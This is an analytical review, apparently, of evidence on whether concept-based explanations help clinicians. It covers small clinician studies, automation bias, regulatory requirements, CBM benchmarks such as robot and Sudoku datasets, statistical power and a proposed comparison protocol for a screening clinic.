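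That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their design. An interactive tool may be more engaging whatever it displays, and a heatmap may point to the wrong place because the model is bad. To separate these explanations, a study would need to use a single model and show the same radiologists heatmaps for some patients and concepts for others. Under the review's own rule, a study with only seven radiologists also has a high risk of bias.

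### Five gastroenterologists, two accounts

Storås and colleagues, whose endoscopy study found evidence of an instrument shortcut, also sent a questionnaire to five experienced gastroenterologists who knew something about machine learning. The questionnaire included Grad-CAM heatmaps, concept heatmaps from relevance propagation, TCAV scores and two kinds of summary that group similar predictions. One summary is a map of the groups, and the other is a matrix showing which concepts matter to each group.

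| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Doctor 4 | Doctor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | Positive | Positive | Mixed | Negative | Positive |
| Concept heatmaps | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| TCAV scores | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Maps and matrices of groups | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive for developers | Positive |
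| Preferred | Grad-CAM | Matrices | Grad-CAM or concept heatmaps, depending on use | None | Grad-CAM, concept heatmaps and TCAV together |

Three of the five preferences include Grad-CAM, and three include concept-based explanations. Only one doctor chose a concept-based explanation alone. Storås and colleagues conclude that preferences vary and that the methods do not yet meet the requirements for clinical use, though they can help developers and researchers.

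Ud Din and colleagues write instead that the gastroenterologists explicitly preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones, such as Grad-CAM, for their clinical relevance. They cite this same paper (number 81 in their reference list), but its table of answers doesn't support the claim. They also count it among the studies that explicitly measured diagnostic decisions, but the questionnaire covered opinions of the explanations and the meaning of the unlabelled groups, and included no diagnostic task.

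The review used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to help extract data from the papers, followed by a manual check. It isn't clear whether the mistake came from the model or from a person. The review includes only six concept-based studies, so misreporting one noticeably affects the overall picture.

Most of the doctors wanted a single explanation, as simple as possible, because they have little time during a procedure. They found Grad-CAM easy to read, and several thought the extra information in the concept heatmaps would get in the way. One doctor would use Grad-CAM to find an abnormality and concept heatmaps to characterise it. This makes sense, since identifying the type of polyp requires a description, not just a location. The doctor who wanted no explanations during procedures thought they would be more useful to scientists.

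The study also tested concepts too simple to help much, since an experienced endoscopist already knows what a polyp is. The paper suggests more specialised concepts, such as the surface structure of a polyp, which might help doctors characterise it faster.

### Accuracy with and without explanations

To show that an explanation improves diagnosis, a study must compare diagnoses made with the explanation to diagnoses made with the prediction alone. Much of the evidence in the earlier sections can't provide this comparison. For example, a program supplied the corrections to the knee X-ray model, and Thapa and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on stored images, not the accuracy of doctors who might use it.

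*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* made the right comparison, testing clinicians with a model's predictions alone and then with explanations added. However, its explanations were prototypes (typical example images), not named concepts. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's predictions, and 14.3 days with predictions and explanations. The predictions reduced the error significantly (p = 0.008), but adding explanations did not reduce it significantly further (p = 0.6).

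Ten people are too few to rule out a small benefit from the explanations. The analysis also treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which ignores how much each person changed and makes a real effect harder to detect. But everyone saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the 1.4-day difference. The safest conclusion is that the predictions clearly helped and that any extra benefit from the explanations was much smaller.

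### Automation bias

If an explanation makes clinicians more willing to follow a model, they will do better when the model is right and worse when it is wrong. Their average performance can hide this harm. Accepting a machine's wrong advice is called automation bias, and measuring it requires cases in which researchers know the model is wrong.

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with six radiologists in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*. The model estimates whether a lung nodule, a small growth visible on a CT scan, is malignant. Like a CBM, it first predicts attributes that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and whether its edge is spiky. It then matches each attribute to a stored example image, called a prototype, and bases its diagnosis on the prototypes.

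Each radiologist judged 36 nodules. For 12 of them they saw only the model's diagnosis, for another 12 they also saw the attribute scores, and for the remaining 12 they saw the scores and the prototypes. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong about half of them, compared with its usual error rate of 7%.

The radiologists were more accurate with more explanation when the model was right. When it was wrong, the attribute scores alone made little difference to their accuracy, but adding the prototypes lowered it. Their confidence in correct predictions was about the same with and without explanations, but their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise with more explanation, when it should have fallen.

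Five of the six radiologists nevertheless said the attribute scores had helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. The radiologists described the explanations as a second opinion and a reminder of the criteria.

The study is small, with only 36 judgements per version for wrong predictions, six from each radiologist. Each version also had a different set of nodules, so differences between versions could come from how hard the nodules were to judge rather than from the explanations. The radiologists saw a single flat image of each nodule instead of the full scan, and knew nothing about the patient. Gallée and colleagues suggest that this may have made them less confident and easier to persuade.

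The balance between benefit and harm depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by g percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by h when the model is wrong. If the model's error rate is e, the overall change is

(1 − e)·g − e·h.

Suppose an explanation raises radiologists' accuracy by 5 percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by 20 points when the model is wrong. Overall, it then lowers accuracy by 7.5 points if the model is wrong half the time, but raises it by about 3 points if the model is wrong 7% of the time. The break-even error rate is 20%. A hospital therefore can't assume it will see the same overall effect as a study. It would need to know the gain and the loss separately, along with the model's error rate on its own patients, which may be higher than in the published tests. It should also weigh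 gains and losses by their consequences, since missing a cancer that the radiologist would have caught alone may matter more than several small improvements elsewhere.

Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly tested safety, including this one.

| Explanation | Clinicians | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | 16 | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
| Arguments for and against a diagnosis | 10 | Accuracy improved, and trust matched the AI's reliability better |
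| Attribute scores and prototypes | 6 | Helped when the model was right, but prototypes did harm when it was wrong |
| Coloured heatmaps | 16 | No improvement in accuracy |
| Several formats, including scores for each input feature | 10 | Clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases it had deliberately got wrong |
| Increasing detail, up to the location of the tumour | 28 | Accuracy fell as detail increased |

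The two clearly positive results came from designs meant to make clinicians think, by giving them cases to compare or an argument against the diagnosis. A concept-based explanation could do the same, though none of these six studies tested one designed this way. For the invented melanoma classifier, it might show the signs against melanoma next to the signs for it, or have the dermatologist look for streaks before seeing the prediction.

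Ud Din and colleagues write that example-based and concept-based explanations support good judgement without causing complacency. For concepts, they cite the ultrasound and endoscopy studies, but neither measured safety, according to the review's own table. Gallée and colleagues did measure safety, using explanations built from medical attributes, but the review discusses their worrying result among the failures of heatmaps. Their study also counts against the claim about examples, because the harm came from the example-based part of the explanations, the prototypes.

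The review also mentions a larger experiment with similar results, which it excluded because people had made the explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps combined with numerical attributes reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. There is currently no good evidence that naming concepts helps clinicians avoid following a model's errors.

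### Benefit to patients

None of the 51 studies in the review measured patient outcomes. Concept-based methods are also rare in the tools that might reach patients. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published up to 2024 and found only seven that used concepts, prototypes or causal models. Only 45 studies reported connecting their model to a clinical decision support system, and few of those models had reached actual use.

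Even a large improvement in clinical work does not establish a benefit to patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* describes an AI system that checked the quality of fetal scans in 34 Chinese hospitals over three years. The system gave the kind of feedback that Bashir and colleagues want to give, on a far larger scale. The share of first-trimester examinations that met the full standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1%, but the researchers caution that nobody has yet shown a direct link to healthier births.

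A simple calculation suggests why such evidence is scarce. Suppose that dermatologists miss 10% of melanomas with a classifier's predictions alone and 8% when they also see its explanations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

melanomas in each group. If one in 50 of the moles they examine is a melanoma, that means 160,000 moles per group. A trial could use a more common outcome, such as unnecessary biopsies, and need far fewer patients. But no study of this kind can be done with ten clinicians and a questionnaire.

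### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies whether or not a developer has proved any of these benefits from explanations. According to Fotopoulos, it classifies AI in digital medical products for diagnosing cancer as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks throughout a system's life and meet requirements for robustness, transparency and human oversight. To meet the transparency requirement, they must give clear instructions and ensure that the people who deploy the system can interpret its output and use it appropriately.

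That requirement specifies a result but no particular method. A heatmap, a list of concepts or a well-documented error rate might each help meet it, but adding an explanation would not be enough if clinicians misread it. Under Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, the people overseeing a high-risk system should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. An explanation that makes radiologists more confident in wrong predictions would work against that aim, even if it used only medical criteria and the radiologists liked it.

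Regulatory clearance does not show that a device helps clinicians. Fotopoulos cites a review of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which only 33 of 717 radiology devices had documented prospective testing and 56 had documented human-in-the-loop testing. A hospital that buys a device with built-in explanations will usually have to find out for itself whether the explanations help its doctors notice the device's errors.

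## Why fair comparison is hard

A hospital can't compare two explanation methods fairly just by running both, because the methods may explain different models, need different amounts of labelled data or use different lists of concepts. Any of these differences can decide which method does better before a doctor sees an explanation.

### Different models need different baselines

A post-hoc method explains an existing network, while a CBM replaces it. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020), which introduced an early way to extract concepts from trained networks, points out that a CBM tries to solve the same task as the original network without analysing it. A misleading TCAV account of a melanoma classifier leaves the diagnoses unchanged, but replacing the classifier with a less accurate CBM makes them worse, however clear the explanations are. Comparing only the explanations therefore ignores the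 main drawback of a CBM, which is that it may be less accurate, and comparing only accuracy can't evaluate post-hoc methods because they don't change it.

The right baseline for a post-hoc method is the same network with either no explanation or a simpler explanation. For a CBM, it is a black box with the same image encoder and training images. If the encoder is already trained, this can be a linear probe, a single layer that predicts the answer directly from the encoder's output. The gap between the CBM and the probe depends heavily on the dataset. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), a label-free CBM scored 97.7% on photographs of flowers, close to the probe's 99.4%, but only 18.4% on artificial birds, where the probe scored 78.5%.

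The encoder also matters. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) raised a CBM's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 90.1% to 96.1% by replacing a ResNet with a newer encoder. They then compared their CBMs with published results for older ones that used older encoders, so much of their lead over the label-free CBM on one dataset (92.5% against 65.1%) may come from the encoder. Published results can also use a different split of the images. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reran one earlier method because that method's random split of the bird photographs could let test images influence the choice of model.

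Even with the right baseline, high accuracy doesn't show that the concepts matter. Many recent CBMs compute their concept values with one table of weights, W_c, and their answer with another, W_f. For an activation a, the result is

W_f (W_c a) = (W_f W_c) a,

which is just one linear classifier. If the list contains enough independent directions, the model can reproduce any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept list with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law. Accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes stayed above 85%.

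Adding a nonlinear step before the concept values fixed this, and using an irrelevant concept list then lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Any comparison of CBMs should include an irrelevant list as a control. A drop in accuracy shows that the choice of list matters, but a detector called "streaks" could still respond to something else.

Methods with different concept lists are hard to compare concept by concept. *CBX-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by having multimodal language models judge the explanations that different concept bottleneck models (CBMs) give for the same image. These judgments can show whether the concepts suit the image, but not whether the CBM used them.

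### The cost of labels

A CBM may need concept labels for thousands of images, while a CAV may need a few dozen. In *Is Disentanglement all you need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) tested how this difference affects results on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. CBMs needed labels on almost 40% of the training images to predict the concepts with more than 60% average accuracy. A method that extracts concepts from a trained network used only 500 labelled images, about 1% of the total. It predicted the final answers well but was worse at recognising concepts that had little effect on those answers.

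Which method performs better therefore depends on the benchmark. A task whose answer depends on every concept favours extraction from a trained network, and one with many unimportant concepts favours a CBM. Researchers can give both methods the same labels, or report results for several amounts of labelled data. Neither approach is entirely fair, because a CAV works best with a few clear examples and a CBM needs a broad sample of ordinary ones.

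### Seventy-two papers about birds

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept-based models published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. Some of CUB's concept labels are wrong, missing or subjective. Correcting a model's prediction of a bird's beak shape also has no clear practical purpose, so a method that does well on this task hasn't been shown to help anyone.

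Only five of the ten most popular datasets have a clear practical use, and all five are medical. The most popular of these, a collection of skin photographs, appeared in 15 papers. Medical labels have problems too, since dermatologists can disagree about whether a lesion has streaks. When a CBM fails on such data, researchers often can't tell whether the model or the labels caused the failure.

Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built artificial datasets in which they know every concept and the rule that determines the answer. They measure two practical benefits. In decision support, an expert corrects concepts and the model gives an answer:

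gain = accuracy of the CBM after corrections − accuracy of a black box.

In automation, the model decides the easy cases and leaves the rest to a person, who may check some concepts so that the model can decide more of them:

work saved = share of cases the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks.

For example, a model that decides 84.0% of cases while a person checks 2.1% of the concepts saves 81.9% of the work.

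### Robots with invisible knees

The decision-support benchmark contains pictures of fictional robots called Glorps and Drents. The rule for telling them apart adds 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 for pointy feet. It subtracts 3 for knees, 2 for elbows and 16.5 from every robot's total. A robot with a positive total is very likely a Glorp. A robot with flat feet, no elbows and three of the five 6-point features scores 1.5 without knees and −1.5 with them, so the answer depends on whether it has knees. The pictures are so small that the models detect knees no better than chance.

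The training pictures included only six of the ten foot shapes in the test. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a CBM that used the concepts in the true rule with one that used a list of concepts drawn from the training pictures, where each of the six foot shapes was a separate concept. They also tried three automatically generated concept lists. The black box was right 88% of the time.

| Concepts | CBM before corrections | After correcting all uncertain concepts |
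|---|---|---|
| From the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| From the training pictures | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| From the training pictures, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With the right concepts, the CBM beat the black box by about 4 points. With the second list, it stayed about 2 points behind, even after perfect corrections, because the concepts on that list could not describe the feet of 40% of the test robots. Three newer designs that let extra information bypass the concepts also failed to beat the black box. The concept embedding model represented the unfamiliar feet, but its final layer had not learned to use that information.

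Replacing predicted concept values with correct ones made the models with automated concepts less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" the models using the models' own answers, replacing each exact value with a standard value for present or absent. For the two concept lists that CLIP did not label from the training pictures, this reduced the CBM's accuracy on the affected robots by exactly as much as the correct values did. The models had relied on leakage, meaning extra information in the exact values, and any correction removed it.

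A simulated expert and a small language model each corrected concepts with about 80% accuracy, but the expert recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model only 11%. The expert was right about knees 80% of the time, while the language model was right half the time. When the two swapped their answers about knees, their results swapped too. A comparison based only on average accuracy would have missed the difference between them.

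A similar problem affects the choice of model. A developer might reasonably force the CBM to ignore knees, since it can't detect them. This makes the model more accurate before corrections, but reduces the benefit of correcting every concept from about 8 points to 1 or 2. Researchers should therefore compare models as people will use them.

### Sudoku boards and an unequal baseline

The task in the automation benchmark is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are correct. The models had to be right on 99% of the boards they decided. When the digits were legible, the standard CBM decided 79.8% of the boards without help, and the black box decided only 2.6%.

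Differences in training labels and architecture probably explain part of this gap. During training, the CBM received 27 concept labels per board, while the black box received only the final answer. According to the paper's appendix, the CBM's network also pooled the digits by row, column and block, while the black box used ordinary image filters and so had to learn the structure of Sudoku from 600 boards. A fairer baseline would give the black box the same pooling. Another would train it on the concept labels without requiring it to predict the answer from the concepts.

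Letting a person check up to three concepts per undecided board slightly increased the work saved by the CBM, to 81.9%. With unlimited checks it fell to 74.5%, because many boards remained undecided even after a person had checked all 27 concepts. That drop reflects the model's final layer more than the task, since anyone who has checked all 27 concepts already knows whether the board is valid, and the developer could program the rule directly.

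Small detection errors had large effects. Blurring the digits lowered the detectors' accuracy from 97.5% to 92.3%, but raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%. The CBM then decided only 58.8% of the boards without help.

### From robots to patients

Skirzyński and colleagues intend the benchmarks to diagnose models, not rank them. They expect a finding to apply to a real task if the same mechanism is at work, but warn that the accuracies may be too optimistic.

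By that standard, some of the findings should apply to medicine. No correction can supply a sign of melanoma that is missing from the concept list. Correcting automated concepts also reduced accuracy on real skin photographs. Before any corrections, a CBM trained on clinicians' labels was 69.0% accurate and a label-free CBM was 69.7% accurate. Correcting every uncertain concept raised the first model's accuracy to 83.8%. The label-free model's accuracy fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections and was 68.8% after every uncertain concept was corrected.

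The Sudoku results apply more narrowly, to tasks where every part must be right. Checking that an ultrasound image meets every item on a list is such a task, so small errors would accumulate in the same way. The 7-point checklist for melanoma adds up points instead, so an error on one sign may not change the result.

The simulated expert is the least realistic part of the evaluation. It is equally accurate on every concept, while real dermatologists probably struggle with the same unclear photographs as the detector. It also never accepts a wrong suggestion out of habit. There is good reason to doubt a method that fails with simulated experts, but success with them is weak evidence that it will help a doctor.

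### The images that define a concept

Two analysts can apply the same method to the same network and get different explanations if they use different example images. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a scene-recognition network and two public collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal.

One method they tested names a network's neurons. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names when used with the two collections. For example, it named one neuron "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. They also trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each collection. Each CAV detected its concept well in its own collection, but the two CAVs for a concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of about 0.08. A TCAV score for "streaks" might likewise change if the example photographs came from a different hospital.

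Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example images that resemble the network's training data. An auditor often doesn't have that data, and few suitable collections have concept labels. The auditor can at least repeat the analysis with two image collections and report only the results that agree, although both collections could share the same bias.

The paper also questions whether networks build their answers from the concepts in such explanations. Many of the concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. On a scale from 0 to 100, the network being explained scored 43.3 for recognising bathrooms, while simple classifiers trained to recognise the concepts scored 39.9 for toilets and 18.8 for showers. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the network ignores showers. The network might use a rough pattern that often indicates a shower but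 misses some.

People can also handle only so many concepts. In a study with 125 online workers, participants marked which concepts they saw in each image. They found 72% of the concepts present when the list had eight entries but only 57% when it had 32, and the longer list took them almost three times as long. When they used the concepts to predict the network's answer, they were right about 64% of the time regardless of list length, compared with 60% for people who saw only example images. Most participants preferred between 8 and 32 concepts. A method that needs hundreds of concepts may therefore do well in an automated test but be unusable by people, although specialists might cope with longer lists in their own field.

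### Five clinicians and a coin

Suppose that five clinicians each choose between two explanation methods, and that none has a real preference. Each choice is then like a coin toss, and there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely outcomes. All five choose the first method in one of them, and exactly four choose it in five. The same is true of the second method, so the chance that at least four agree is

2 × (5 + 1) / 32 = 37.5%.

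The questionnaire for gastroenterologists that a later review misreported had only five respondents, too few to establish a general preference even if the review had reported it accurately. If clinicians had no real preference between two methods, all five respondents would still agree by chance 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. If 70% of clinicians really preferred one method, a study would need nearly 50 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

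Asking each clinician about more cases helps less than it seems to. If n clinicians judge m cases each, and a share ρ of the variation in their accuracy comes from differences between clinicians, the judgements are worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five clinicians, 40 cases each and ρ = 0.2, the 200 judgements are worth about 23. However many cases they judge, the total can never exceed 5/0.2 = 25. Having the same clinicians use both methods removes some of this problem, but only to the extent that the methods help them all equally.

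Lay participants are easier to recruit. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, analysed data from 705 people in two studies. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other told apart two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, two of which the CBM got wrong. Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of help from the same CBM.

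| Help from the CBM | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The label alone accounts for most of the improvement. The three versions with help did not differ significantly overall in either study. The sparrow study had about 860 judgements per version, but detecting a difference between 79% and 83% would take about 1,500 per version, even if all the judgements were independent. The earlier blackjack study had 13 people per version.

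The evidence that showing concepts helps comes from narrower comparisons. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). In the sparrow study, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86% after the researchers excluded the 35% of people who never edited any, significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). But people who choose to edit may be more careful, and the researchers can't identify equally careful people in the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails. This reduces the concern, but care may matter more for unfamiliar birds. The email result is more convincing because it includes everyone in their assigned group.

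### Too many tests

An analyst who tests eight concepts at five layers runs 40 tests. If no concept has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00125. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. That result and all those before it are counted as significant, and the expected share of false positives among them is at most 5%. Both corrections make it easier to miss a real effect.

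A TCAV result may not hold when the same network is retrained, even after training many CAVs and correcting for multiple tests. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) applied TCAV to a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They tested three concepts at three layers, trained 200 CAVs for each combination and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Then they trained the same network four more times from different random starting points. In four of the nine combinations, at least one of the new networks gave a significant result in the opposite direction from the original.

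The paper counts three combinations as replicated, but one of them was not significant in the original network, so it does not meet the paper's own rule. The other two do, and both concern the earliest layer tested. Training 200 CAVs could not have revealed the problem, because they all describe the same network.

Whether this instability matters depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that networks of this type use irregular heartbeats needs to test several networks. A hospital auditing one network needs reliable results only for that network, but would have to repeat the audit after retraining it.

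Each additional metric adds another test. Alshami and colleagues score CBMs on five properties and find trade-offs between them, so the best model depends on which property matters most. Kumar and Ahuja found that one faithfulness measure ranked a random explanation above a perfect one. A researcher who tries enough metrics can probably find one that favours their own method, which is a good reason to choose the metric before seeing any results.

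### A protocol for one comparison

*Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) used both TCAV and a CBM with six concepts to grade eye photographs. Their outputs can't be compared directly because TCAV describes a whole class of photographs, while the CBM's concepts describe a single photograph. Suppose a screening clinic has a network that recommends whether to refer a patient to a specialist, and the clinic wants to know whether to keep the network and explain each recommendation with CAVs or replace it with a CBM. The clinic would settle the following before testing the two options.

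| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model | The existing network and a CBM, with the same type of image encoder and the same training photographs |
| User | Screening staff who did not help to build either model |
| Task | Decide whether to refer each patient |
| Concepts | The same six signs, with the same names and layout, in both explanations |
| Labelling cost | The hours that experts spend labelling for each method |
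| Baselines | Staff alone, and staff who see only the recommendation |
| Outcome | Share of correct decisions, reported separately for right and wrong recommendations |

For each photograph, the CAV explanation lists the signs that the network's activations indicate and whether each one makes referral more likely. The CBM explanation uses the same format, so that neither method does better just because its display is nicer. A third version lets staff edit the CBM's concepts, and two baselines bring the total to five.

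The main test uses photographs for which both models make the same recommendation, so any difference between the explanations can't come from the recommendation itself. This leaves out mistakes that only one model makes, including some by the CBM that may be easy to spot from its concepts. The clinic should also test photographs on which the models disagree, but report those results separately.

The two methods could need very different amounts of labelling. If a label takes five seconds, labelling six signs on 5,000 photographs for the CBM takes about 42 hours, while labelling 100 photographs per sign for the CAVs takes 50 minutes. The clinic could also build a post-hoc CBM from the CAVs and compare its accuracy with the CBM's on stored photographs, to see how much accuracy improves with the extra 41 hours of labelling.

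There are four planned comparisons: each explanation without editing against the recommendation alone, the two explanations against each other, and the editable CBM against the fixed one. The Bonferroni threshold is therefore 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Suppose that the clinic wants to detect an improvement from 55% to 68% on wrong recommendations, the difference that Bogani and colleagues found with emails. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each version needs about

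11.15 × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 0.13² ≈ 307

judgements of wrong recommendations. If each person judges 36 photographs per version, 12 of them with a wrong recommendation, that means 26 people. Judgements by the same person aren't independent, so the clinic should run a small pilot and expect to need more. Each person sees the versions in a different order and never sees the same photograph twice, so that practice and memory don't favour one version.

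The clinic also has to decide in advance what result would justify replacing the network. That depends on each model's error rate as well as its explanations. Suppose the existing network is wrong 10% of the time, and staff with the CAV explanation are right in 95% of the cases the network gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 91.5%. If the CBM's explanation raises the 60% to 68% and leaves the 95% unchanged, replacing the network improves overall accuracy only if the CBM is wrong less than about 13% of the time.
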